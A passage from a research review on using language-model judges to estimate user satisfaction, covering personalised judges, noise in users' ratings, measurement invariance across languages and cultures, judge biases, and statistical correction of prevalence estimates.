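A developer can also give the judge information beyond the transcript. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of how much this helps. They gave GPT-4 and three other models facts about a person, such as education, location and religion, and asked which of two answers that person would choose. Most of the answers expressed opinions or preferences rather than satisfaction.

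GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. In one dataset, one answer openly matched the description and the other didn't. GPT-4 was right 94.6% of the time on that dataset and averaged 65% on the other three.

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to "persona sparsity", meaning that the known facts about a person often have no bearing on the question. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. Such facts leave the last term of the variance formula near zero.

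The effect of shortening the descriptions fits this explanation. By the published counts, GPT-4 correctly predicted 63.4% of answers to opinion surveys with the full description, 61.2% with only three important facts and 58.8% with only the person's religion. For preferences between chatbot replies, which are closer to satisfaction, it was right 72.7% of the time with either the full description or religion alone. The researchers think that one reply was often so much better that the person's identity hardly mattered.

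People given the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 survey questions, the majority answer of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4's answer was right 62.3% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model might find clues that it missed, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty came from the descriptions.

GPT-4's certainty ratings at least partly predicted its accuracy. The researchers had it rate its certainty out of 100 and used 80 as the threshold for high certainty. It was right on 80.4% of the survey questions above the threshold, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Only 16% of the questions were above the threshold, so a judge that answered only when it was certain would have left most of them unanswered.

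A person's past decisions may be more useful to a judge than facts about that person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies and later explain their choices aloud while watching a replay. The researchers then showed a judge one to eight of an annotator's decisions and had it predict others by the same annotator. The judge was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate with these examples than without them. The spoken explanations helped most, while records of how annotators had used the interface often made the predictions worse.

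The 9.9-point gain was the largest among dozens of combinations of model and prompt, so the typical gain was smaller. And the annotators were judging other people's conversations. Wang and colleagues' user-memory judge did get better at predicting people's ratings of their own conversations, but much of that improvement may have come from learning how strictly each person rates.

### Information that judges misuse

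In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one reply in each pair with access to memories about the person and the other without. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the reply with memories in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred the one without in 41.9%, and saw little difference in the rest.

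A language-model judge received the same memories and predicted the participant's choice. It was right in 59.6% of cases, about as often as if it had always chosen the more popular kind of reply. It also favoured replies with memories much more often than the participants did. These figures cover only the 291 comparisons in which the participant called one reply "much better", so they leave out the hardest cases.

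The researchers then trained a small model on features of the replies, such as whether a reply made unwarranted assumptions about the person. It was right 72.8% of the time on people whose choices were not in its training data, compared with 59.6% for the judge. Both had the same questions, memories and replies, so most of the 13-point difference reflects how well they used that information. The judge's score therefore understates how much an outsider could know about what the participants wanted.

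In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract facts about users from WildChat conversations, and three annotators checked the results. Many of the facts went beyond the evidence. The model took one request for a translation as evidence that the user was learning French, and a request for a fictional cover letter as evidence that another user had five years of marketing experience.

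The researchers then paired the users' attributes with new requests and asked which attributes should affect the reply. Each of the three annotators marked about 20% of the 3,969 pairs as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the attributes the models selected were irrelevant according to the majority of annotators. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, with the explanation that the answer could mention creative processes.

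A judge that marked every attribute as irrelevant would have been right more often than any of these five models. The published figures imply that the majority of annotators considered about 18% of the attributes relevant, so such a judge would be about 82% accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the five, reached 72%. It found 84% of the relevant attributes, but only by also selecting many irrelevant ones. Training on the annotators' decisions raised the accuracy of a model with only four billion parameters from 53% to 87%.

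The language models also overrated the finished replies. Zhang and colleagues had models write replies using only the attributes that annotators considered relevant, and the annotators judged 54.6% of these replies no better than generic ones. All five models gave higher ratings than the annotators, and the highest rank correlation between a model's ratings and the annotators' was only about 0.37. Several models gave credit for openly mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions made little difference to the annotators.

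But the annotators in this study were also judging relevance for users they had never met. Their agreement with each other was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.43. The language models' judgments matched each other more closely (0.60) than they matched the annotators' (0.30). The users might have wanted an assistant to consider more or fewer than 20% of the attributes. The study shows that models and people differ on which personal facts matter, but it can't show whose judgments are closer to the users' own.

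### A simulated user who knew the whole need

PersonaCUABench seems to test the argument directly by comparing a reader who knows what the user wanted with one who doesn't. After each run, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. An outside judge, a fresh copy of the same model, scored how well the agent had served the user.

The table shows how well these scores tracked whether the task was done. Action tasks change something on a website and either pass or fail. Information tasks are graded by the share of requirements met.

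| | Outside judge | Simulated user at delivery | Simulated user after seeing what changed on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a success outscores a failure, action tasks | 56% | 62% | 76% |
| Correlation with the score, information tasks | 0.33 | 0.59 | not tested |

The simulated user separated success from failure better than the outside judge did. The outside judge also received the user's profile and the full original instructions, so the simulated user's knowledge of the need can't explain the difference. But the judge had to assess the agent against what the person had said and who they were, while the simulated user played someone who wanted what was in the instructions. The benchmark also defines success by those instructions, so the rater that treated them as its own goal had an advantage.

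Much of the rise from 62% to 76% probably reflects better evidence, since the user could now see whether the site had changed. But in 138 of the 343 failed action runs that the researchers examined in detail, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, for example by requesting a draft. The simulated user considered the task done in 62% of those 138 runs at delivery, but in only 7% after seeing the unchanged site, because its original instructions still called for the agent to finish. Part of the later rating's closer match with the benchmark's definition of success therefore came from penalising agents that had obeyed the user. Li and colleagues treat the rating at delivery as the better measure of whether the user was served.

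Two human annotators rated 990 of the results for satisfaction without seeing the hidden instructions. Their ratings agreed more with the outside judge's (weighted kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user's at delivery (0.37 and 0.44). This fits the argument if outsiders share impressions that the user doesn't have. It could also mean that the simulated user was a poor imitation of a person.

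Some of the model's ratings look arbitrary. In one task, a simulated older user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked for a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. Two agents both stopped without sending the offer, but the user gave one a 5 and the other a 2. Differences between the agents' messages may have justified this, but randomness in the model's answers could also explain it.

In a cleaner experiment, two judges would answer the same question about the same runs, but only one would see a full description of what the user needed. With real people, the users would have to write down beforehand what they wanted, which might change what they ask for.

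### How far to trust the user's own rating

Researchers have only the user's rating, which may depend on mood, how the user reads the scale, or passing irritation with something else. Treating each user as definitely satisfied or dissatisfied, as in the argument so far, is therefore a simplification.

There is little evidence on how often users would give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

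A simple model translates this into a limit for judges. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability r, independently each time. Two reports then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.68,

which gives r = 0.8. A judge that knew everyone's underlying preference would match only about 80% of their answers. For strong preferences the same calculation gives about 85%, so the trained model's 72.8% is closer to the limit than it first appears.

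These estimates are rough. With 75 comparisons, the rate of agreement could be from about 57% to 79%, which puts r between 0.69 and 0.88. The true uncertainty is wider because only ten people took part and each answered repeatedly. The model also doesn't account for participants being able to answer "about the same" the second time. The test can't distinguish changes of mood from careless answers or real changes of mind. It also measured only choices between two replies, and satisfaction scores for a single reply could be more or less stable.

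People also have trouble repeating judgments that don't depend on their own wants. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Part of the noise in satisfaction ratings probably comes from the difficulty of using a rating scale.

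Noise in the ratings raises the error floor. Suppose 70% of the users with a given transcript feel satisfied, but one user in ten clicks the wrong button. The share of positive ratings is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the floor rises from 0.21 to 0.22. More importantly, the noise keeps the floor above zero. Even a judge with perfect information about how each user felt would have a squared error of at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when tested against the clicks.

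Judges add noise of their own. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran the same judges three times on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, and some newer and larger models in the study were more consistent on another task. A developer can also reduce this noise by averaging several runs, whereas users will rarely agree to rate the same reply several times.

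None of this makes outside raters a better standard for satisfaction. A user's ratings can vary from day to day and still be right on average, and repeated ratings would show how much they vary. The user is also the only person who knows directly what they wanted when the transcript leaves it out.

A customer like the one with the T-shirt orders can be wrong about what the agent did and still be right about whether he is satisfied. His opinion may change when he finds the mistake, but both opinions accurately report his satisfaction at the time. Researchers therefore need to specify when they ask users for a rating. A rating at the end of the chat measures how the user felt on leaving. A later rating comes closer to measuring whether the assistant helped, though by then the user may have forgotten much of the conversation.

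Outsiders can sometimes stand in for users, at least for a group average. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, some participants dropped out before rating their own recorded conversations, so the researchers had other people rate those conversations. After adjusting for translation quality, comprehension and other factors, they found practically no difference between 1,358 ratings by the original speakers and 380 by replacements (0.009 points, p = 0.87).

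Two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree about every conversation, because a stranger may rate one conversation too high and another too low. The speakers and strangers mostly rated different conversations, so comparing their averages can't show how often they would have agreed on the same one. To measure that, researchers would need a rating from the speaker and a stranger for each conversation, and ideally a second rating from the same speaker to show how much agreement was possible.

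## Errors that differ by task, language and culture

If a satisfaction judge gives a company's Japanese users lower scores than its American users, there are at least three possible explanations. The Japanese users may be less satisfied. They may be equally satisfied but show it less in what they write. Or the judge may have learned from ratings by groups that use the scale differently, so that a 3 from one group reflects the same opinion as a 4 from another.

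Only the first explanation is a difference in satisfaction. To compare the groups, the company needs scores with measurement invariance, which means that the same score stands for the same level of satisfaction in every group. *Position* (2025), a paper on the use of human tests for AI systems, gives a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Among people with the same actual satisfaction, the distribution of scores should be the same in every group. The groups can still differ in how satisfied they are on average.

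There are also weaker forms of invariance. Suppose that

score = a + b × satisfaction + random error.

If b is the same in both countries but a differs, an equal rise in satisfaction raises the score equally in both. The company can then compare how much a new version of its assistant improved satisfaction in each country, but it can't tell which country's users are more satisfied. Having the same b is called metric invariance. The company can compare average satisfaction between the countries only if a is also the same.

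SPUR's Gratitude item shows how invariance can fail. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied in each of two groups. In group A, 60% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users thank the assistant. In group B, everyone does, because thanks are a routine way to end a conversation. The judge adds 5 points whenever a user thanks the assistant.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 70% | 70% |
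| Users who say thanks | 45% | 100% |
| Average points for Gratitude | 2.25 | 5 |
| Share satisfied among users who say thanks | 93% | 70% |

Group B's average is 2.75 points higher although its users are no more satisfied. Within group B, the thanks item doesn't help identify satisfied users, because dissatisfied users say thanks just as often. A group B user who says thanks and whose other items add up to −3 would get a total of 2 and the label SAT. Learning a new rubric from group B might not help, since SPUR doesn't check whether its SAT items are rarer in conversations that users disliked.

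Differences in how people use rating scales affect the users' own ratings. For the user-memory judge, a 4 counted as satisfied and a 3 as dissatisfied. If equally satisfied people tend to give a 4 in one group and a 3 in another, the groups' labels will differ, and a judge that predicts every rating correctly will reproduce the difference.

### Moving a rubric to another task

Lin and colleagues tested how well a rubric transfers between tasks. They scored the booking and film conversations with the rubric SPUR learned from Copilot, then scored each collection with a rubric learned from that collection. The table shows how much each collection's own rubric improved the weighted F1, and how many of its items were not in the Copilot rubric.

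| Collection | Gain in F1 | New SAT items | New DSAT items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWOZ | 20.8% | 6 | 8 |
| SGD | 9.5% | 3 | 4 |
| ReDial | 9.2% | 5 | 4 |

These gains could be relative to the Copilot rubric's score or in percentage points. Assuming they end at SPUR's main results, the Copilot rubric scored about 49 on MWOZ, 66 on SGD and 61 on ReDial if the gains are relative, or about 38, 63 and 57 if they are in percentage points. Either way, it did worse on MWOZ and SGD than GPT-4 did with no rubric (53.6 and 71.9), so a rubric from the wrong task can apparently be worse than none.

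The Copilot data differ from the other collections in language and in the source of the labels, as well as in task. The Copilot labels are thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users who wrote in several languages, while the other collections are in English and were rated by annotators whom Sun and colleagues hired. A rubric learned from MWOZ could therefore score better partly because it captures how those annotators judge. Applying the MWOZ rubric to SGD would better test the effect of the task, since the language and the source of the labels would stay the same.

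Rubrics transfer badly partly because the same behaviour can mean different things in different tasks. Someone who asks an assistant how tides work, then why there are two a day, has probably found the first answer interesting. For someone booking a hotel, every extra question delays getting a room.

Both the Copilot and MWOZ rubrics count follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. The MWOZ rubric also has a DSAT item, Lack of Proactivity, for a user who "has to ask basic questions" about details that the assistant should have provided. If the assistant recommends a hotel and the user writes "Does it have parking?", both items could apply and cancel out. Which item fits better depends on the earlier conversation. If the user had already mentioned her car, the assistant should have told her about parking. The question also counts against the assistant on the annotators' scale, because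 an assistant that takes extra turns to meet a request can't get the top score.

Similarly, a user who drops an earlier preference without giving a clear reason counts as dissatisfied under the MWOZ rubric, but this would be a normal way to use an assistant when looking for gift ideas.

### Hard tasks and long replies

A judge's overall accuracy can hide large differences between tasks. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, manual reviews matched a language model's satisfaction scores in just over 87% of cases. An average of about 87% could come from 95% agreement on easy conversations and 79% on an equal number of hard ones. In that case, any measured difference in satisfaction between easy and hard tasks would partly reflect the judge's errors.

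*Speaking the Right Language* found that users had lower SPUR scores when Copilot underestimated their expertise, and that the effect was stronger for more complex tasks. Models estimated both expertise and satisfaction from the conversations. If they misread complex conversations more often, or in a particular direction, their errors could partly explain the difference between simple and complex tasks. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same prompt template for expertise in every domain, but the scores are comparable only if the template works equally well in all of them.

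The right length for a reply also depends on the task. In *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 411 people about how they used AI assistants. Fewer than 40% preferred detailed replies to concise ones for leisure, such as film recommendations and games. A judge that favours long replies would probably overestimate satisfaction with replies about leisure more than with technical explanations.

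Judges differ in how much they favour longer replies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models' preferences between a reply and an expanded version of it, where a positive score meant the model favoured the longer one. Llama 3.3 scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 (almost neutral) and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12 (a slight preference for the shorter version). When the shorter reply lacked something useful, all five usually chose the complete one.

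In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs. In 248 of these (59%), people preferred the shorter answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one. Whether this shows a bias toward length depends on how often people preferred the shorter answer overall. If they did so in 59% of all pairs, a judge that made mistakes at random would produce the same figure.

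These tests measure opinions about quality rather than satisfaction. A similar bias in a satisfaction judge would distort comparisons between tasks whose replies tend to differ in length.

### Judges and their relatives

A company may also compare assistants, and invariance then requires the judge to give equally satisfying replies the same score whichever model wrote them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested something close to this with four families of open models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the replies from every pair of families, in both orders. The replies from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge rated its own replies.

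Support is the share of comparisons that a family won, counting a tie or a split verdict as half a win. One way to look for bias is to check whether a judge gives its own family more support than it gives the others. The last column of the table shows this comparison, with some values calculated from the published averages. The column before it compares how different judges rated the same family's replies.

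| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | about +6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | about +6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | about 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own model families equally when the replies stay the same and only the judge changes. In the last column, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair because the whole panel rated Qwen's replies the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

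Real differences in quality don't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a subset of pairs that people had also compared, adjusting for their verdicts hardly changed the estimate. Replies from a judge's own model family were more predictable to it, which statistically accounted for about 61% of the effect. But the models are old and also unreliable, since swapping the order of the replies changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

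When a judge gives one group of users, such as those in one country, higher scores than another, the judge may be biased or those users may really be more satisfied. Researchers studying how judges score replies can give different judges the same text, but they can't hold users' satisfaction fixed. They need other evidence of satisfaction to tell bias from a real difference.

### The same conversation in another language

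Researchers can change the language of a text while keeping its content almost fixed. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) did this with LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of replies in which one follows the instruction better. A language model translated each item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and four judges chose between the two replies in every version.

Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the language changed, depending on the judge and the version. All four judges were most accurate in English. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.5% in English to 87.8% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 78.8% to 72.8%. Some translations may have altered which reply was better, but 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed when 19 suspicious items were excluded.

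When Yin had the judges compare an English reply with its Chinese translation, they rated the two as tied in 82% to 98% of cases and chose the Chinese version more often in the rest. Their problem was reading or weighing the Chinese text less reliably, rather than a simple preference for English.

A satisfaction judge could also have this problem, and the same kind of test would reveal it. But translated transcripts can't show whether people in different cultures express satisfaction differently. Suppose an American user writes "that didn't work" where a Japanese user would have written "ok thanks". A judge may correctly interpret the American's complaint when it is translated into Japanese, and still miss the dissatisfaction behind the Japanese user's "ok thanks".

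Evidence from more languages suggests that judges commonly have trouble reading the text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 for judges' consistency across languages. It also reports that judges agreed with people better when choosing between two replies (0.49) than when scoring replies directly (0.31), and that agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Most satisfaction judges score directly, which is the harder task. The review also reports that a judge trained on six languages together did worse than separate judges for each language, which resembles the result for SPUR's rubrics.

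Some criteria may transfer across languages better than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed relatively well across languages on visible features, such as whether a reply refused a request, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. By analogy, an item that checks whether the user pointed out an error may work in more languages than one that checks whether the user expected a more humorous reply, but this needs testing.

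Comparing a judge's average scores between languages is not enough to show whether the judge is biased. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) measures the spread of these averages with the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A large spread could come from a biased judge or from replies that really are worse in some languages. The judge could also be biased when the spread is small, because its bias could cancel out a real difference in quality.

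### Dissatisfaction in Polish, Spanish and Japanese

Saito and colleagues studied conversations that people had in their own languages rather than translated ones. They used Polish and Spanish conversations from the ChatGPT dissatisfaction dataset and collected new ones in Japanese. Users again labeled their own conversations.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve in each language for Local Outlier Factor, which detects unusual messages. All languages use the same OpenAI embedding.

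| | English | Polish | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 107 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Dissatisfied messages | 147 of 824 | 20 of 152 | 6 of 29 | 50 of 192 |
| Random ranking | 17.8% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 26.1% |
| Assistant's reply | 26.2% | 32.8% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
| User's next message | 20.0% | 15.9% | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| Reply and next message | 27.5% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| User's previous and next messages | 32.8% | 16.7% | 30.6% | 30.7% |

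In English, adding the user's previous message raised the detector's score by 12.8 points. It raised the score by 0.8 points in Polish and 5.0 in Spanish, but lowered it by 1.0 in Japanese. In those three languages, the detector did best when given the assistant's reply and the user's next message. Saito and colleagues suggest that people may express dissatisfaction differently across languages and cultures.

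The table is weak evidence for this. The English gain almost vanished with a different embedding, so it may not reflect anything about English speakers. Saito and colleagues also had enough English data to train the detectors, but in the other languages they applied Local Outlier Factor directly to the test messages. Spanish had only six dissatisfied messages, so each could contribute up to 17 points to the area under the curve. They call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from that of sample size.

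The share of dissatisfied messages was twice as high in Japanese as in Polish, but this doesn't show that Japanese users were less satisfied. The Japanese participants were recruited separately, through a crowdsourcing site. They may have had different tasks, used a newer version of ChatGPT or had a different idea of what counts as dissatisfying.

Two conversations show why a cue such as repetition may not transfer. A Polish user asked ChatGPT to calculate how many seats three parties would win under the d'Hondt method, got an explanation of the method, and repeated the request almost word for word. As a reader would expect, the user was dissatisfied. A Japanese user looking for a television series corrected ChatGPT by writing the equivalent of "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television", but had not marked the previous reply as dissatisfying.

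Saito and colleagues suggest that dissatisfaction may be less explicit in Japanese, citing research that Japanese speakers disclose less about themselves than English speakers. That could explain why some dissatisfied users remain polite, but it fits this user badly, because they objected plainly and weren't dissatisfied. Perhaps the user considered the reply a harmless misunderstanding. The researchers also mention individual differences as a possible explanation, which one conversation can't rule out.

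### How people use rating scales

Users' own ratings are the obvious standard for a judge, but they may not be comparable between countries. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how people answer questionnaires. Lee and colleagues found in 2002 that Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. In 1995, Chen and colleagues found that people who valued individualism were less likely to choose the midpoint, even on questions unrelated to individualism. Oh and colleagues also link differences between European and Asian product ratings to extreme response style, a preference for the ends of the scale.

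A researcher could correct for such habits by comparing each person's scores with their own past average, as the user-memory judge does. But that would also remove any real difference in satisfaction between the groups. If every user in one country were unhappy with the assistant, the correction would treat them all as strict raters.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. It could affect surveys such as the one in *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), which covered 4,641 people in seven countries. Those who had used AI for emotional support rated their agreement with statements about its benefits, their trust in it and their use of it. Britons and Americans answered more positively than people in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands, even after the researchers controlled for age, religion, socioeconomic status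 and other characteristics.

Britons and Americans may think more highly of this kind of support, or they may be more inclined to agree with statements in general, which would also produce higher ratings if most of the statements were favourable. Demographic controls would not remove this effect. Adding unfavourable statements would help, because someone who agrees both that the assistant helped and that it wasted their time is probably not describing an opinion.

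In that survey, country accounted for only about 4% to 6% of the variation that the demographic characteristics didn't explain, so nationality is a poor guide to what one person thinks. It can still matter for averages, because if country accounts for 5%, national averages typically lie about 0.22 standard deviations (√0.05) from the overall average. That could be more than the difference between two versions of an assistant.

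People can also rate an assistant more generously than they describe it. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about using an assistant, and a model then rated their answers. The participants' explicit ratings were much more lenient and correlated only weakly with the sentiment of the interviews. If this gap varies between countries, a judge could match users' ratings well in one country and seem too harsh in another, even if it assesses the text equally well in both.

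### Chinese and English questionnaires

The 2024 survey of AI users compares satisfaction between language groups more directly. It collected 297 responses to a Chinese questionnaire and 114 to an English one. For most uses, the Chinese respondents were more often satisfied and less often dissatisfied. For example, about 9% of them were dissatisfied with AI as a source of creative ideas, compared with 18% of the English respondents. The main exception was solving problems in specialised fields, such as engineering. This had the second-highest satisfaction among the English respondents, but only about 58% of the Chinese respondents were satisfied with it.

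A preference for the midpoint would make people less likely to report dissatisfaction, which fits the Chinese answers, but also less likely to report satisfaction, which does not fit them. A general tendency to give higher scores would not explain why the difference was reversed for problem-solving. This suggests that the groups differed in more than how they used the scale. For example, they may have used different assistants or brought different problems.

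The sample is small for drawing conclusions about cultures. Only about 40% of respondents used AI for creative ideas, so the 18% represents roughly eight people, and the difference from 9% could easily be chance. The researchers distributed the questionnaires mainly through graduate students' and professors' social media. They also recruited English respondents through WeChat and a programme for international students, so many of them may not have come from English-speaking countries.

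Oh and colleagues similarly point out that, in conversation data, one language can span many cultures and one culture can use several languages. They criticise WildChat, the public collection used in several studies of user feedback, for its English and Western skew. English accounts for 53.7% of its queries, 21.6% of its IP addresses are in the United States, and more than 40% are in Western countries.

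These figures also suggest that WildChat includes many people outside the West, some of them writing in English. Sorting the conversations by language would put English-writing users in Texas and Singapore in the same group. A rubric developed mostly on English conversations may also work poorly for users who show politeness in ways that English lacks. Oh and colleagues describe a Korean user who felt slightly offended when ChatGPT switched to informal speech. An English translation of the conversation could lose that switch, which is the only evidence of what went wrong.

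### The missing test across cultures

No published study appears to have tested one satisfaction judge against users' own ratings in several cultures. The case study by Saito and colleagues comes closest, but it has few conversations and did not test GPT-5.1 or any other language-model judge outside English. User Reported Scenarios includes users' own ratings from 23 countries, but the published tests of judges on it covered an average of about 25 sessions per country, too few to compare countries.

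Older satisfaction estimators also failed to generalise to a different user population, according to *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019). The researchers therefore collected 1,042 ratings from both novice and experienced users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. But each group had only five people, so one person's unusually generous ratings could be mistaken for an effect of experience.

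A better test would recruit a broad sample of users in several countries and have them use the same assistant, partly for tasks of their own and partly for a shared set of tasks. It would then need four kinds of evidence:

1. Each user rates the conversation immediately afterwards, and later reports whether the problem was solved.
2. All participants rate the same ten recorded conversations, translated into their language, as if they had been the user. Differences here suggest differences in how people use the scale.
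3. Readers from the user's own country estimate the user's satisfaction from the transcript.
4. The judge scores every transcript with the same rubric and cut-off, in the original language and in English translation.

Researchers could then compare users in different countries who were about equally satisfied, after adjusting for how they rated the recorded conversations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
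|---|---|
| Ratings of the recorded conversations match, but users' ratings of their own differ | Satisfaction differs |
| Ratings of the recorded conversations differ | People use the scale differently |
| The judge misses dissatisfaction that local readers notice | The judge misreads how people there express it |
| The judge and local readers both miss it | Users there don't show it in the transcript |
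| The judge does better with the English translation | The judge reads the original language poorly |

The recorded conversations are the weakest part of this design. If people in one country really find blunt replies more unpleasant, they will have a good reason to give a blunt assistant a lower score, and the adjustment will wrongly correct for that opinion as if it were a scoring habit. Using recordings whose quality hardly anyone would dispute, such as one in which the assistant makes a booking in the wrong city, would reduce this risk.

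The test would also have to be large. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 60% of dissatisfied users in one country and 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 dissatisfied users in each country. If 16% of conversations left the user dissatisfied, they would need about 2,400 conversations per country.

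## What averages over many conversations can show

A judge that is often wrong about individual users can still estimate the right share of dissatisfied users if the number it misses is about the same as the number it wrongly flags. Shi and colleagues tested the rubric behind WildFeedback on 50 WildChat conversations, comparing GPT-4's labels for single messages with labels that expert annotators agreed on. The figures in the table follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

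| | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages, according to annotators | 16% | 30% |
| Share of messages, according to GPT-4 | 16% | 17% |
| Annotators' cases that GPT-4 missed | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4's cases that annotators rejected | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4 wrongly reported satisfaction about as often as it missed it, so its total for satisfaction was right. It missed dissatisfaction far more often than it wrongly reported it, so its total for dissatisfaction was little more than half the annotators'. As a result, GPT-4 found satisfaction and dissatisfaction about equally often, while annotators found dissatisfaction almost twice as often as satisfaction.

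### From the reported rate to the true rate

Let p be the true share of dissatisfied users. A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of dissatisfied users that it flags (the same as recall for DSAT). Its specificity, Sp, is the share of satisfied users that it leaves unflagged. The share of all users that it flags is then

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 60 of the dissatisfied users and 90 of the 900 satisfied ones, so its estimate of the dissatisfaction rate is 15% when the true rate is 10%. Scoring more conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10%.

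With a specificity of about 0.956, the errors would cancel and the judge's estimate would be 10%, which is correct. If the true rate then rose to 20%, the estimate would be only about 16%. A judge whose average was accurate may therefore become inaccurate when satisfaction changes.

A company that knows Se and Sp can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.10.

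Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags satisfied and dissatisfied users equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

The correction can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, the judge detected only about a fifth of failure patterns and gave a failure rate of 0% for one batch. When the judge's rate is 0%, the formula gives zero or a negative number no matter how many failures the judge missed, so finding the true rate requires independent human labels.

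Error rates measured on one set of conversations may not hold for another. In the 50 conversations that Shi and colleagues checked, GPT-4 wrongly found satisfaction in about 5% of the messages that had none. In all of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, it found satisfaction in only 1.3% of utterances, or about 2.6% of user messages if half the utterances came from the assistant. Correcting for a 5% error rate would give a negative rate of satisfaction, so that error rate can't be right for the whole collection. The checked conversations were apparently unusual, averaging more than ten utterances compared with about four in the collection.

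### Real and false differences

Comparisons can be sound even when the reported rates are wrong. If Se and Sp stay the same, the reported rate changes by J times the change in the true rate. With the judge above, whose J is 0.5, a fall in dissatisfaction from 10% to 8% appears as a fall from 15% to 14%. The company would see only half the improvement but would correctly conclude that dissatisfaction had fallen.

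The comparison fails if the judge's errors differ between the groups, as they may between languages or tasks. Suppose a second group is also 10% dissatisfied, but its users complain less openly and Se is only 0.3. The judge reports

0.10 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 12%,

which makes the second group look happier by three percentage points. Correcting both rates with the first group's Se and Sp makes this worse, because the second group's rate becomes (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 4%. The false difference has doubled to six points.

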